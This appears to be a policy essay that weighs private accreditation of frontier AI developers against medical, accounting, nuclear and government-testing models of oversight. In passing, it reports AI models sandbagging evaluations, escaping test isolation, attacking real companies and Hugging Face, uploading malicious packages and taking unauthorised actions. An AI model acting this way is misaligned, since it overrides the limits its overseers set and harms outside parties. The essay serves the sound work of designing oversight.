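Advice on drawing out a model's full abilities has improved. In early guidelines, METR (2024) recommended giving a model some extra training and the best available tools, but described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using its own method. By July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, had published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, follows the order of an evaluator's work, and gives more specific advice on drawing out abilities. However, best practice doesn't bind anyone until a regulator adopts it or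 a contract requires it.

Evaluators also report different information. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* attributes this to the different positions and interests of developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. If Pellworth reports 12%, Dunmere reports 82%, and neither describes its harness, the Under Secretary could easily conclude that one is incompetent.

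Models may also behave differently during testing. For example, a model may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Brundage and colleagues include a search for sandbagging at AAL-2, where auditors can look at some of the model's internal workings. An AAL-1 auditor mostly sees the model's answers, and a model that can't do a task may give the same answer as one that is sandbagging.

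Surgery centres have a milder version of this problem, since staff may take more care while surveyors are watching. But surveyors can also read records from months when no surveyor was there. For the same check, an AI auditor would need logs of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which would contain private conversations.

Finally, results depend on who does the testing. Brundage and colleagues note that the success of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, varies with the testers' skill. Even equally skilled assessors can often disagree. If two assessors each gave a developer's safeguards the correct verdict, pass or fail, 80% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree about only 68% of developers.

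Two state teams assessing the same surgery centre would at least use the same list of conditions, though nobody knows whether they would agree more often.

### Medical standards were vague too

Supporters of AI accreditation can reasonably reply that medical standards also began vague, and that accreditors helped to write better ones. On this view, waiting for a finished standard would be a mistake, because people learn what the standard should contain by inspecting companies. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) takes a similar position on behalf of the industry, calling for the science and practice of evaluation to advance alongside "longer-term standards".

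The history of American hospitals strongly supports this reply. In 1917, the American College of Surgeons drew up a one-page Minimum Standard for hospitals. It required doctors to meet at least once a month to review their work, and hospitals to keep accurate and complete records for every patient. It also required laboratories and X-ray departments to have competent supervision, but did not define "competent".

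The College then inspected 692 of the larger hospitals, and only 89 passed. Its leaders reportedly burned the list in a hotel furnace to keep it from the press. But the programme survived, and by 1926 the College had an 18-page manual. By 1950 it had approved more than 3,000 hospitals.

The Joint Commission took over this work in the early 1950s, and its standards shaped the federal ones. The 1965 Medicare law barred the government from setting higher general health and safety requirements for hospitals than the Joint Commission's, a limit that Congress removed in 1972. Private accreditation also came before federal rules for surgery centres, as AAAHC was already accrediting outpatient facilities when the federal conditions took effect in 1982.

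A standard can be short, incomplete and vague in places and still be worth inspecting against, as the one-page standard that 87% of hospitals failed shows. Inspectors using a similar standard for AI might find just as much to criticise, particularly in companies that have never let an outsider check whether they follow their own rules.

The history gives less support to the case for competition. One organisation wrote the Minimum Standard, and one organisation then dominated hospital accreditation for more than half a century. Hospitals that disliked the standard could ignore it, but they could not easily get an equally respected certificate from a rival with an easier standard. The FRONTIER Act would have several IVOs write different standards from the start. They might copy one another's best ideas and converge, but American hospitals provide no example of this.

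The 1965 law also shows how an accreditor that writes the first good standard can gain a lot of influence over the regulator that is supposed to supervise it. The law kept the government from requiring more of hospitals than their main accreditor did, and Congress took seven years to change that.

The early standards did not solve the problem of measuring outcomes either. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who helped to found the College's programme, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. The Minimum Standard required records and meetings but no particular results, so a hospital could pass with poor surgeons if they had the right qualifications and kept full records.

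Codman's idea was practical because hospitals treated patients every day and could usually find out whether they had recovered. Later researchers used this kind of evidence to show which procedures worked, and accreditors could then require those procedures. AI evaluators can learn in a similar way from frequent events, such as successful attempts to get past a filter, but not from catastrophes that have never happened.

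AI guidance is developing much faster than hospital standards did. Nearly half a century passed between the Minimum Standard and the first federal conditions for hospitals, in 1966, while METR's guidelines and the NAAIMES document are 28 months apart. But both mainly cover how to run a test, so an accreditor would still have to decide which results should fail a developer.

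## What else differs between surgery centres and AI developers?

AI developers would differ from surgery centres even if the Commerce Department published conditions for them as definite as CMS's conditions for surgery centres. There would be only a few developers to inspect, and their models would change between visits. Failing an inspection might have little effect on a developer. Catastrophes would be too rare to show whether inspections worked, and the inspectors would depend on the companies for future jobs and access to secrets.

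### Too few developers to sample

MedPAC's *Ambulatory surgical center services* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts 6,436 Medicare-certified surgery centres in 2024. That year 248 new centres opened, about 40 times the number of companies in the White House accord.

CMS could check an accreditor by resurveying a sample of its clients and drawing conclusions about the rest. This is unreliable when the sample is tiny. The table shows the highest miss rate an accreditor could still have, at the usual 95% confidence level, if a regulator repeated some of its audits and found that it had missed nothing.

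| Audits rechecked, all without a miss | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 67 | 4% |

An accreditor that misses something serious in 10% of its audits has only a 4% chance of getting through 30 rechecks without a miss (0.9 to the power of 30), so 30 clean rechecks are good evidence that its miss rate is below about 10%. But an accreditor that misses something serious in 63% of its audits still has a 5% chance of three clean rechecks. After only three, the regulator can't rule out that the accreditor misses something serious in more than half its audits.

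With six developers and four accreditors, each accreditor would do about three assessments a year. Even if the government repeated every assessment, it would need ten years to repeat 30 from each accreditor. By then the accreditor would have different staff and methods, so the early results would be weak evidence of how it works now.

Having so few developers to accredit also makes an accreditor financially dependent on each client. Even an accreditor with all six developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year, would make only $3 million a year if its costs were $27 million, mostly salaries for specialists it can't easily replace. If one developer moved to a rival, the accreditor would lose $2 million a year.

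A regulator with six developers could read every audit report in full instead of sampling. It could also check individual findings, which would mean 40 judgements to examine in an audit with 40 findings. This would help, but the same team made all 40 judgements, often from the same assumptions, so 40 correct findings are much weaker evidence than 40 correct audits.

Companies in a small industry are also easier to compare. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all within one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. No surgery centre accreditor could cover so much of its industry so quickly. But METR could compare the four companies only because it assessed all of them itself, and competing accreditors with one company each could not do that.

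### Audits that go out of date

In a hypothetical case, an accreditor inspected Anthropic in January 2026 and followed a surgery centre's timetable. METR's *Updates* page lists the dates of METR's work on Anthropic's models, which roughly indicate when the models came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The imaginary accreditation begins |
| 12 March | METR publishes a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 |
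| 9 June | METR publishes its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 |
| By September | Anthropic has two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | METR publishes its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| January 2029 | The next inspection is due |

The evaluations of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 came 105 days apart. At that pace, about ten models would get a pre-release evaluation during one three-year accreditation, not counting the models in between. Surgery centres change more slowly. Tarrow Creek's doctors will probably remove cataracts next spring much as they do now. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion from an AI audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

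The FRONTIER Act's six-month limit is a big improvement on three years, but a developer could still release a model or two between reports. Careful reviews also take time. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by that date. A regulator waiting for this opinion would have received it 16 weeks late, and Opus 5.5 had arrived in the meantime.

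Tests of AI models become outdated as the models improve. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to show one. METR relied partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. An accreditor that wrote those tasks into a standard in the spring would have needed a new standard by the summer.

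Inspecting models at release would also be too late for some risks. A surgery centre can't injure patients until it starts treating them, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. METR investigated on site. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 AI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

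Some subjects, such as governance and safety culture, change more slowly, and Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic deep assessments for those. They would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

Another answer to the timing problem is to keep inspectors inside the company. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work there with access comparable to an employee's. It expects them to observe models during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy them (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This deals with the timing problem better than any inspection schedule could. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may begin to think like them.

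### What would a developer lose?

Being cut off from Medicare is a serious threat to a surgery centre. Traditional Medicare and its patients paid surgery centres $7.5 billion in 2024, according to MedPAC. About 5,800 centres billed the programme, so the average was roughly $1.3 million each, excluding payments for patients with private Medicare plans.

No AI developer depends on its accreditor's approval in this way. These are the main things a law could take from Quillmoor, the invented developer, if it failed an assessment:

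| Penalty | What Quillmoor would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day, under the July FRONTIER Act | One violation lasting a year costs $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion |
| A blocked release | The new model's income, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Models already on sale keep earning |
| Government contracts | Its public-sector customers | It may have few of them |
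| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | A rich company may choose to go without |
| Liability protection | A defence against lawsuits | This matters only if victims would otherwise sue and win |

For an AI developer, a blocked release is the closest equivalent to a surgery centre losing Medicare payment. Suppose the developer Quillmoor expects its next model to earn $200 million a month. A 90-day delay would cost it about $600 million, while 90 days of fines at the maximum rate of $1 million a day would cost $90 million, so Quillmoor would rather release the model and pay the fines.

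Contracts and insurance are slower but could work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's mistakes has good reason to prefer a strict auditor. However, Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm, and no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes in full.

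CMS has power over surgery centres largely because it buys their services and can stop. A government that bought a lot of AI could set conditions in the same way, without new powers to punish developers, but a developer with mostly private customers could decline to sell to it.

For now, outside evaluators mostly have only the power that developers choose to give them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. That conclusion carried no legal penalty, and a month later METR published its evaluation of a more capable model.

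Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right, since a bank can't remove its supervisor.

Publicity could still have some effect. Businesses that can't test a model themselves may prefer one that has passed a demanding audit, and Brundage and colleagues expect good results to help developers win cautious customers. A developer might then lose sales over a critical report even without a legal penalty, but only if customers read the reports and can tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

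### Accidents common enough to count

Surgery centres rarely harm patients, but they do so often enough to measure. In 2024 the median centre had 9.9 hospital visits within seven days of the procedure for every 1,000 colonoscopies, down from 12.0 in 2019. The 2024 figure was 5.2 for urology procedures, 2.3 for orthopaedic procedures and 1.0 for general surgery.

Researchers can use figures like these to test whether accreditation works. They would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in hospital visits after colonoscopy. Surgery centres perform around a million colonoscopies a year on traditional Medicare patients, so a sample that size is plausible. Researchers would still have to account for centres choosing their own accreditors. MedPAC also complains that the official measures leave out eye procedures, which make up half of Tarrow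 Creek's work.

There is no comparable figure for AI catastrophes, and collecting one would require catastrophes to happen. The usual substitute is near-misses, events that could have been much worse, and several have happened in 2026.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Each test required a model to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model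 stopped when it identified its targets as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test.

None of the incidents Anthropic describes comes close to the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. But they exposed faults in its models that could contribute to one, such as explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

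Near-misses can also provide numbers. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Twenty runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, so an accreditor could learn in an afternoon what would take hundreds of thousands of colonoscopies to learn about a surgery centre. However, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic is rightly cautious about inferring from this how they would behave in the real world.

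Counting incidents is less reliable than rerunning them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth that had happened in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The count rose because Anthropic had looked harder, so a regulator that ranked developers by reported incidents would penalise the ones that searched most carefully.

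A surgery centre can't improve its figures on hospital visits by not looking for them, because the figures come from Medicare claims. A patient from Tarrow Creek who ends up in hospital counts whether or not Tarrow Creek hears about it. Outsiders sometimes discover AI incidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's own tests. But most of the evidence is in the developers' own logs, which can be wrong. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined after the OpenAI incident turned out to be fake.

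People can also disagree about what an incident shows. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it also blamed two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. An accreditor that relied on the first report would have asked for better network settings but no changes to the models.

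Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. The delay over the January incident supports this. Congress has at least paid attention to near-misses. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act in response to the OpenAI incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

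It is harder to tell whether fewer near-misses would mean a lower chance of catastrophe. Fewer break-ins during tests would probably mean a lower risk of a model escaping its developer's control, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether terrorists could use a model to make a virus.

### Who is qualified, and what may they see?

Funding for AI auditing has grown quickly. In November 2025, METR (2025) was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, a combined average of at least $400 million a year.

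The evaluation teams are still small. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic in October. In March, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. For a similar test at OpenAI in October, METR sent one employee, who worked with one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both tests found new weaknesses, so a couple of good evaluators can achieve a lot. But $1 billion can't produce experienced evaluators quickly, and the fastest way to find more is to hire them from the developers.

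Surgery has a milder form of this difficulty, since the people best able to judge a surgeon's work are other surgeons and nurses. But a nurse who offends one surgery centre while inspecting it could apply for a job at more than 6,000 others. There are perhaps six major developers that a specialist in dangerous AI capabilities could work for, and the specialist may soon have to inspect one of them.

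Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This seems sensible, though experts are scarce and their expertise is lost while they wait.

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company sets out its own test of independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its first two embedded partners show how hard this is to satisfy:

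- Accenture takes Anthropic's money for the work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it might not want to fall out with an important supplier. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.
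- METR lives on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. However, METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it free access and computing credits. Gyges quotes its admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff to be a serious check. But METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including in the May review. This is some evidence that friendships don't determine its conclusions, though we can't know what a team of strangers would have found.

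Secrecy is the other obstacle. A surgery centre has to protect its patients' privacy, but its methods for sterilising instruments are not secret, and state survey findings are public. An AI developer's methods are among its most valuable property, and some details could help criminals.

METR's terms with Anthropic show how this affects audits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. A newer agreement removed Anthropic's power to stop publication and gave METR far more access. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under this agreement, but Anthropic redacted most of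 the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

So METR learned more, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, and that talk of "auditing" may be premature while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Opacity is a particular problem when competing accreditors are supposed to learn from one another, because a rival can't copy a good method or point out a bad one if the developer has blacked out the results.

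The best reply is that the public doesn't have to see everything if the regulator does, as it would under the July FRONTIER Act. Government staff could then compare methods across developers, but they would need the expertise to do so, and outside researchers would not get the chance to spot errors.

Sharing secrets with auditors also creates more places to steal them from. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. With four accreditors, developers would rely on four organisations to protect their secrets, and a newcomer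 competing on price might skimp on security.

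## Which changes to the design would answer these problems?

Much of the danger in competition comes from letting developers choose and pay their accreditors, and a regulator could end both practices while keeping the accreditors private. A written federal minimum and regular government rechecks would reduce much of the remaining danger. But a regulator needs considerable technical skill to make these changes work, and there are only about six developers, so it could use that skill to inspect them itself.

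### A federal minimum, with competition over methods

Without a common standard, an accreditor can win clients by asking less of them, and the regulator can't prove that it has. The Commerce Department could instead write conditions that every developer must meet, as CMS does for surgery centres, and leave accreditors to compete over how they check them. A first version might require that:

- the developer tests every model before its own staff use it, as well as before release;
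- testers use the strongest tools a capable user would have;
- outside specialists try to steal the model weights at least once a year.

Quillmoor would fail on the first of these, because nobody has tested the model its engineers use.

A regulator could also settle some disagreements between honest assessors. Pellworth and Dunmere differed over whether a group that could complete six steps towards a virus would manage the other four. The regulator can't discover the answer, but it could tell both firms to assume the group would succeed. That assumption might be wrong, but it would be public and apply to everyone, so Quillmoor would gain less by hiring the more optimistic firm.

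Evidence from New York's emissions tests supports this change, since competition did little harm where the test was hard to manipulate. A vague minimum standard achieves much less. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare, general framework. He expects Illinois's audits to become a race to the bottom, because developers will pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them.

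The main drawback is delay. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a regulator must consult the public and justify each change to binding requirements. AI tests can become useless within months, so the regulator could put lasting duties in the rule and publish the current tests separately. Developers would still supply much of the data and expertise behind those tests, so Khan wants the methods published and independently validated, with the public body making the final decision on them.

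A minimum standard also needs a penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's findings. Bullock wanted Congress to write the power to impose it explicitly into the law, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that infer such powers from broad wording.

A state may act before the federal government does. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that California's governor proposed in November baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

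### Assignment by lot and a common fund

If the regulator assigns accreditors, developers can't shop for a lenient one. It could pick at random from the licensed accreditors with no conflict of interest, and pay them from a compulsory industry fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. The fee would be fixed, and high enough to cover a thorough audit.

The Gujarat trial, which cut false passes by 80%, is the best evidence for this, although its rechecks and accuracy bonuses may have caused part of the drop. There is also a precedent in South Korea, a rich country, where many listed companies can choose their auditor for six years, after which the financial regulator assigns one for three. Companies there have complained about higher fees.

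Anthropic has proposed a milder rule in a draft bill, which would let developers pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would prevent the most obvious kind of bribery, but an evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

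Assigning accreditors to developers makes competition less likely to improve auditing, because an accreditor that is sure of a third of the work has little reason to try harder. The regulator could give more work to accreditors whose findings held up when government staff repeated their audits. Accreditors would then compete to satisfy the regulator rather than developers, which is better unless the regulator itself wants to go easy on the industry.

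Conflicts of interest could also leave few accreditors to draw from in the lottery. If one of three accreditors is a large customer of the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's managers, only one can be in the draw.

### A ban on selling advice

CMS is banning mock surveys so that accreditors don't judge their own advice. US law on company accounts has gone further since the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling listed clients several other services, including designing their financial systems.

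For AI, the ban would have to cover an accreditor's sister companies and a period before and after each audit, perhaps two years. It would reduce the number of skilled auditors, because many of the people who are best at attacking models earn their living doing it for developers, and some would give up auditing rather than lose those clients. The evidence for a ban is also weaker than the evidence for assignment, since accounting researchers disagree about how much consulting fees damaged audits.

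The FRONTIER Act has a less obvious version of this conflict, because an IVO would recommend corrections and then judge whether the developer's response was adequate. If Pellworth recommended a particular filter and Quillmoor installed it, Pellworth would be judging its own idea. It would be safer for Pellworth to describe the fault and the result it wants, and leave Quillmoor to design the filter.

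### Rotation

An accreditor that stays with one developer for years may come to share its assumptions. Khan names rotation and independent selection as standard answers to the problem of clients hiring and paying their own auditors. Under the 2002 law, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, although the firm can stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

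AI accreditors might need shorter terms of about two years. A new accreditor has no reason to hide what the last one missed, so each change of accreditor would give the regulator a partial check on the previous one's work.

But a new team has to learn how the company works. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, nearly all of them expected a first-year audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. Rotation also spreads a developer's secrets. With three accreditors and two-year terms, all three would know them by the fifth year.

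Rotating auditors achieves little if the client picks the next one. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, and many of them still filed false reports.

### Repeating part of every audit

Rechecking a sample of whole audits doesn't work with so few developers. Government staff could instead repeat part of each one.

Suppose an audit consists of 40 separate checks, and the accreditor got four of them badly wrong. If the government repeats one audit in four in full, it has a 25% chance of picking this one. If it repeats ten randomly chosen checks from every audit, it has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four errors. The two approaches take about the same amount of work and find the same number of errors on average, but with the second, no accreditor can hope that its audit will go unchecked.

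The government should choose the ten it will check only after it has the accreditor's report, so that the accreditor can't take more care over those. The technicians who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat also gave no warning.

For this to work, the developer would have to keep an exact copy of the tested model, and the accreditor would have to save its software and settings. Otherwise the two teams might get different results simply because the model or the test setup had changed. The government would also need access to the same secrets as the accreditor.

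Repeating an accreditor's checks shows which ones it did badly, but not which ones it never thought of doing. Government staff should therefore spend some of their time running their own tests.

### Audits triggered by events

A developer can train a model and start using it between two scheduled audits, so the regulator could require a smaller review when a developer starts a large training run, first lets its staff use a new model, releases one, or has a serious incident.

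No finished model exists at the start of a training run, so the reviewers would check that the company could contain the model and protect its weights, and that it had planned tests for later stages of training. This review would have been a good time to look for the faulty isolation that let models attack real companies in 2026.

Somebody has to define the events that trigger a review. Khan gives a discouraging precedent in Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report. Developers would also have an incentive to describe a major change as a minor update, or to split one training run into three. A trigger based on the total computing power used since the last review would be harder to avoid.

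Accreditors would need spare staff for reviews they couldn't schedule in advance, and a late review could hold up a release. In its June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI proposed that if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating a model, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the evaluation requirement most when the government was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. That seems right, though developers would need some assurance that the extensions would end.

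### Private auditors under a public board

Some people would keep private auditors but copy the system used for financial audits instead. Brundage and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the 2002 law created, as their model. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It also writes auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

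Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte finished a review of Arthur Andersen and found its quality controls satisfactory. This is a reason to doubt the FRONTIER Act's plan to have one IVO recheck another's work.

The board's own inspections are tougher. Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an audit can be poor even when the company's accounts are correct. Still, more than 20 years of inspections haven't made audits reliably thorough.

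A board like this would suit an industry with thousands of audited companies, but with only six it would have much less to do. Its inspectors would also lack an equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that let the accounting board's inspectors say an auditor was wrong. The board would be vulnerable to politics too. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board, though the Senate dropped that provision.

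### One body for the whole industry

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States roughly every two years. Its teams include staff borrowed from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and gives the results to the company's chief executive, but doesn't publish them. The industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

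A plant can't shop around, because there is only one INPO. Chief executives also see how their plants compare with everyone else's. They have reason to care about a weak performer, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

INPO works alongside the government, which still licenses nuclear plants and can close them. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Pressure from peers worked after the shutdown. INPO told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the chairman and the president soon left.

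Like the nuclear companies, AI developers fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. OpenAI would lose a great deal by showing Anthropic's engineers how it trains a model. An AI version would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, and a government able to act on their findings. None of the three main bills in Congress proposes this. It would probably appeal most to developers, because the industry would control the inspectors and could keep the results private.

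### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

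Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills. The evaluators inside each company would test models before staff or customers used them, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

CAISI could also make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No surgery centre accreditor has a comparable power over how quickly medicine advances.

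The bill would remove both accreditor shopping and fees from clients, and evaluators on site would notice a new model at once. The government could move evaluators between companies to stop them growing too close to any one company. The 18-month wait for most of the bill's measures is a bigger weakness, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, those delayed measures would start in September 2028. At this year's pace, Anthropic alone would have about five more models evaluated before release during the wait.

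Khan, of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, made the general case for government testing in June, when she commented on OpenAI's blueprint, which would have CAISI certify private assessors. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of the cloud services it buys because there are too many for its own staff to check. But there are only about five frontier labs, so Khan argues that government-run assessment could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. Few qualified private assessors exist yet, so somebody has to build the capacity either way. Government testers would not depend on developers for fees and would be closer to classified information about weapons.

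### Pay, expertise and political pressure

The usual reply is that the government can't hire the testers it would need. Khan accepts much of this. Special hiring powers, such as those Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme, would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap. Most credible testers would come from the developers, so the government would need the same cooling-off periods as private auditors.

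The government would also have to work to use its own advantages. Testers would need security clearances, and intelligence agencies would need a way to share intelligence with a body in the Commerce Department. Khan thinks making these arrangements could be harder than gathering the intelligence.

Political pressure is a more serious objection. A government tester could face orders to go easy on the whole industry or to be hard on one company. Bullock doubted in July that the Commerce Department would make AI safety a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about it. A month earlier, the same department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to one of its models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Much of the online comment was about the administration's motives.

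Private accreditors offer limited protection. A minister can't order them to change a finding, but the official who licenses them could threaten their licences. Written standards and published results would help under either system, because outsiders could see when a decision did not match the evidence.

Bullock also gives a reason to build government expertise whichever system Congress chooses. If AI turns out to be a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to deal with it, and it can't acquire the necessary skills in a few days or months.

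### Six developers and three accreditors

A rough calculation shows how many people each system would need. Take the six companies in the White House accord, which Stan lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the Commerce Department licenses three accreditors and assigns two companies to each by lot, on these assumptions:

- each company has a full assessment every six months, which takes eight people four months;
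- each also has four smaller reviews a year after events such as a new training run, and each review takes four people one month;
- once a year, government staff repeat a quarter of one full assessment at each company;
- each person spends ten months a year on this work.

The 12 full assessments take 384 person-months and the 24 smaller reviews take 96. That makes 480 person-months, or 48 assessors, with 16 at each accreditor. The six rechecks take another 48 person-months, or about five people. The other figures in the table are guesses.

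| Staff needed | Three accreditors | Direct government inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 48 | 48 |
| Managers, lawyers and security staff | 18 (six at each accreditor) | 8 |
| People repeating part of the work | 5 | 5 (from outside the inspectorate) |
| People licensing accreditors, drawing lots and running the fund | 6 | 0 |
| People writing standards and acting on reports | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **87** | **71** |
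| **Of whom government employees** | **21** | **66** |

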